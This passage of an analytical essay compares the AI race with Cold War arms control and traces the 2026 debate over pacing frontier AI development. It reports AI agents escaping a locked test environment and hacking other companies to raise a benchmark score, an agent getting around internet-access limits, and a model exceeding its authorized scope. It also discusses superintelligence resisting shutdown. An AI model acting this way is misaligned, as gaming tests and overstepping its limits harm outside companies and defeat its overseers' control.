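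Under the ABM Treaty, by contrast, each side could use its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission handled doubts about compliance. Its duties, which *Arms Control Discourse* reprints, included dealing with accidental interference with monitoring and voluntary exchanges of information. The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and officials complained for years before Soviet leaders admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

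Missile defences are also easier to monitor than biological weapons. A missile-defence radar is as big as a building and has few innocent uses, while a fermenter that grows anthrax can also grow vaccine. Verification therefore depended partly on the technology, and negotiators in 1972 could not have made the ban on biological weapons verifiable just by writing a stricter text. Two treaties are too few to prove that verification made the difference, but the contrast fits the game models, in which restraint lasts only if each side can see it.

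### A third danger

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would repeat two dangers of earlier arms races, being overtaken by a rival and starting a war, and would add the danger that humans lose control of the AI they build.

At most one side can win the race, and it may not be the United States. War could start in several ways. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, which might tempt weaker nuclear states to automate their launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, is a partial precedent. Both sides might expect to win because they had measured each other's AI differently, or because one did not know that hackers had compromised its weapons. A country might also attack a rival close to superintelligence, a danger that *The Manhattan Trap* also warns about.

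Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that last possibility. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. Officials are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a preventive war over it. A campaign that convinced them superintelligence was close could therefore make them more careful but also make war more likely, unless it also convinced them that the winner of the race couldn't control the superintelligence.

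Loss of control has some precedent in earlier arms races. Soviet scientists lost control of anthrax at Sverdlovsk, and false alarms have brought nuclear forces closer to launch than anyone intended. Unlike anthrax, a misaligned superintelligence might try to stop people from containing it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between humans and AI, in which each fears that the other will act first. The researcher Katja Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that an AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the AI itself might win.

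If nobody can control superintelligence, the case for a shared account of its danger is stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1945 the United States had good reason to think it could control its own bombs, so a warning about them applied mainly to countries that lacked them. A warning about uncontrollable superintelligence applies equally to the country in the lead, though a government confident in its own engineers may ignore it.

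Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, and that if many groups can build a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. They consider joint safety research more promising than strict limits on AI, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

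The comparison between bomb locks and AI safety techniques is encouraging but incomplete. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, but a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a company. Governments may therefore hesitate to share such a technique, and sharing it may speed up the race.

### What the rival hears

American warnings about China also reach people in China. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that this could make the race real. If Chinese leaders believed American companies' claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, they could sensibly try to catch up by any means, including theft, or try to stop everyone by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Either response would convince Americans that they had been right.

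Werner cites two Chinese measures as evidence: limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion fund for China's chip industry, announced in May 2024. However, China was responding to American export controls, which cut off its supplies regardless of how anyone described them. The measures show that restrictions provoke countermeasures, but they are weak evidence that talk of a race does so on its own.

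Werner proposes that America reduce China's fears by giving other countries controlled access to advanced models and a share of the benefits, but does not want China to reach parity. That is hard to reconcile with Soviet behavior in the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while it was behind and signed the ABM Treaty after it had caught up. A country that is behind may see any offer to slow down as an attempt to keep it there. An American lead might still help if it persuaded China that racing was hopeless, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect, but the Soviet Union did not give up in 1961, when America was ahead.

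### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The governments that negotiated arms limits in 1972 owned the weapons, but private companies build frontier AI, so a treaty would bind those companies only if each government could supervise its own companies. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks that only money and physical limits now restrain them. A government that learns about new models mainly from the companies selling them also has a harder time detecting exaggeration than the US government did in the missile-gap dispute, when the CIA had its own analysts and could contradict the Air Force.

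Missiles earned nothing once built, and their cost gave both superpowers a reason to accept limits on missile defence. Limits on AI, by contrast, would require companies to give up revenue and customers to give up useful products. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, a University of Chicago thesis, lists general-purpose use and dependence on private industry among the features that separate AI from earlier strategic technologies. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputed that there was an arms race in military spending, because AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. He preferred to call it an "adoption competition". But commercial investment can drive a race just as well, and a defence ministry can't end that race by cutting its own budget.

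A treaty between two countries may also fail to cover everyone who poses a danger. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. If it mainly spreads destructive power, a catastrophe could happen even if Washington and Beijing both kept to an agreement.

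AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals. The Corona satellites gave the United States an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles, according to the Center for the Study of National Reconnaissance. A model's capabilities can't be photographed, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to find, and in that respect AI today is more like missile defence than germ warfare. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors who counted data centres would then miss it.

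## The 2026 debate over slowing AI development

In 2026, people who had told opposing stories about AI began to describe its dangers in similar words. The heads of rival companies said that development might have to slow down, and officials in Washington and Beijing both said that humans should stay in control. This episode comes closer than any earlier one to testing whether rivals act differently when they describe the danger in similar ways. But the effect is hard to isolate, because AI systems were also breaking into companies' computers, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the United States was holding midterm elections.

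| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for early access to their most capable models |
| June 12 to 30 | Export controls lead Anthropic to suspend two models |
| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
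| September 25 | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China |
| September 29 | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| October 15 | Anthropic says outside evaluators have started work |
| November 16 | The Commerce Department tightens its chip controls |
| November 19 | Trump and President Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The June measures dealt mainly with the danger of the wrong people getting hold of a powerful model, while the July incident raised the danger of a model doing something nobody had asked it to do.

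### From a letter to a slowdown

OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

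A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published their letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included senior executives. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) noticed that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found a rival.

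The employees asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the same terms. Its statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A company could agree with the whole letter and still train its next model as fast as before. Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, the letter attracted a wide range of people partly because it did not specify who would have to slow down or when.

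Public alarm grew in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that had 172 million views, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

Four days later Amodei went further than the employees had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for that forecast.

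Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He called current models a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He thought that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it well, they could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models, but would take the time to make them safe and let outsiders verify their safety.

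He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit independent evaluators and give them much the same access as employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express describes the essay's four levels of agreement with China, which range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

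Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg did not support it, and ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he cited Meta's delay of its own model and implied that the industry had no need to slow down together. That fits his August essay, in which he argues that safety comes from a balance of power, because someone who fears a few companies acting together has reason to distrust a slowdown they negotiate.

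In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared its share sale. A leader gains if everyone slows down together, because its rivals are less able to overtake it. That advantage doesn't explain why Altman agreed, since OpenAI was losing on Karpf's account, but Altman gave up little by agreeing while there was no limit to obey.

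### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argued that if America slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and that if those projects survived the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted to deny China AI chips and the machines that make them, improve security at AI companies, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. The proposal adds a slowdown to his 2024 entente strategy.

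If America leads by six months and China doesn't slow down, American companies can't slow down for the year or two that Amodei wants without losing their lead. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If each month of American delay set Chinese developers back half a month, a six-month lead would allow a 12-month slowdown.

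These invented numbers also illustrate a conflict within Amodei's proposal. If America stops Chinese companies from copying its models, they depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown holds them back less. Suppose each month of American slowing now delays them by only a quarter of a month. A six-month lead would allow only eight months of slowing, and America would need a nine-month lead to get back to 12. Better security might well lengthen the lead by those three months or more, but the first three would only make up for the slowdown's weaker effect on Chinese companies.

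Other critics thought demanding chip controls would ruin the request for cooperation. Shultz objected that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. He also disputed that American companies were carefully preventing such failures, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of "concerning" behavior. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He would begin with what both countries stand to lose. He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he noted that it did not test political leaders.

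The New Indian Express makes a similar case with a game model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model's "Subversion" outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up. This outcome ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not when its chip supply is cut. Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. The criticism of his emphasis is fair, but a shortage of chips limits how far a country can catch up, even if it is determined to.

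Compliance may be harder to check than either side of this argument acknowledges. Amodei compared a limit on AI's self-improvement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the superpowers capped missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express replies that an outside observer could not tell a data centre building the next model from one giving users recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but an agreement with China would then require each government to trust evaluators in the other's laboratories, which is more intrusive than anything Soviet and American leaders needed in 1972.

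### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Within three days of the essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". He repeated that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In Paris the year before, Vice President Vance had suggested that safety rules might benefit big companies. The administration was suspicious of the companies both times, for nearly opposite reasons, but its conclusion did not change, as the absorption hypothesis predicts.

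The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, fitted the essay into a different narrative, describing the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is weaker evidence than it seems that the essay was absorbed into an existing narrative, because Amodei had explicitly asked for barriers to China's AI development, and a Chinese reader could see that without holding an old grievance. The newspaper omitted his offer of cooperation, just as Trump's officials omitted his reasons for fearing a race.

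Official Chinese statements were milder than the newspaper. On September 21, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI during trade consultations. Two months later, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words about human control, so Xi's remark is poor evidence that the 2026 warnings changed anyone's mind in Beijing. It does show that China was willing to repeat the point to an American president in person.

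Chinese scholars said little in public that clearly set them apart from their government on this question. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that officials should now put the two presidents' understandings into practice, but he was talking about relations in general. Xiao, at Tsinghua, had gone further by calling the race narrative misleading and proposing a channel for reporting incidents, which is roughly what the governments later announced.

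### One word with two meanings

The September announcement promised an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

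Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains, while MIRI uses it for AI far beyond human ability. Members of the safety community had spent years trying to get governments to take superintelligence seriously, but officials who call everything from chatbots to drones superintelligence have adopted the term without the forecast that made it alarming. State media's accounts of Xi's remarks in November used the term "artificial intelligence" instead.

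Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both countries to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. Bessent described a narrower agenda in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They were also setting up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He did not mention slowing down. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

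It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent said around November 10 that the dialogue had begun and the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19, but neither government seems to have publicized a separate session. If the Shenzhen talks counted as the exchange, presidents and trade officials discussed AI alongside soybeans and tariffs. Xiao had wanted the two countries to keep shared risks separate from their rivalry.

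After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this. In 2024, both governments had announced in writing a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the terms Bessent described, an officer who approves a target list in two seconds has taken part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defined which decisions humans must make.

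Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rules require licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump meanwhile delayed tougher limits and told reporters he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

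The governments talked about common dangers and argued over chips in the same week. Amodei would see no contradiction in that, since he wanted both. The situation also resembles the early 1970s, when the superpowers limited missile defences through the ABM Treaty but kept building warheads. That treaty restricted something both sides might otherwise have built, though, while nothing announced in Shenzhen required either country to do less.

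### What the companies did

Companies changed their conduct more than governments did, and outside evaluation is the clearest example. On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

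These terms came out of a dispute. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The two companies also choose their own reviewers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because sharing intellectual property turned out to be costly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

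Anthropic's coming share sale is a better commercial explanation for this step than fear of liability, since buyers may want reassurance, while an evaluator's report could give a court a record of risks that the company knew about. Still, the story about pacing explains why the step took this form. If companies are to slow down together, each needs evidence that the others have slowed, and Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any such promise. Six visiting evaluators at one company cannot supply that evidence yet, and although they can report that Anthropic is moving too fast, they cannot make it stop.

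The training pauses are more simply explained as responses to specific incidents. Altman said that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks that August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September it paused training more broadly after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The August run restarted, but it is unclear from public reports when the later pause ended. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training after incidents of its own, and Meta delayed its model in the weeks after one of its systems hacked another company.

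Each company held back after its own system had misbehaved. If the shared story had been the main cause, at least one company with a clean record should have slowed down because of what happened at OpenAI. Amodei asked for this when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The story may still have mattered indirectly. A company that sees AI as an ordinary product might fix an agent's escape like any other bug and carry on, while one that fears losing control has a reason to stop and look for other problems.

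OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is harder to interpret. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI had reasons to do this even if it didn't fear a catastrophe. Business customers would hardly want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could have faced claims for any damage the agent caused. This apparent sacrifice therefore does little to show whether the company's fear is sincere or marketing.

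The White House Accord on Super Intelligence placed the smallest burden on its signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force. It resembles Amodei's first step but sets no limit on the pace of development, so Trump could sign it two weeks after rejecting a slowdown. Politics probably explains the timing better than a change of belief. Millions of people had just read Coxon's warning, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In Shenzhen, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would stifle the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it".

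### A law that was still an outline

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turned from voluntary promises to legislation. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing at the frontier. He opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, and said compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits.

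Those last two positions are some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted rules for its own convenience would normally ask for a single federal standard that replaced state laws and limited its liability, and Google had already asked for a federal standard to replace state laws. However, Amodei proposed only that companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, which is close to existing law. He did not propose strict liability, under which they would pay even if they had been careful. He also gave up nothing by proposing a law that Congress was unlikely to pass soon.

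The essay also called for three bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. All three aim to keep chips and chipmaking technology from China. They might slow AI development there, but Congress had only an early outline of a law that would slow Anthropic.

Some politicians wanted much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027. She shared a November 22 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they regulated the industry. Wang had earlier warned Congress about falling behind China, when he was head of Scale AI.

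Wang himself asked only that AI researchers leave the "default path". Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on China, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would not, an agreement with Beijing could remove his first reason and still leave him opposed to a pause.
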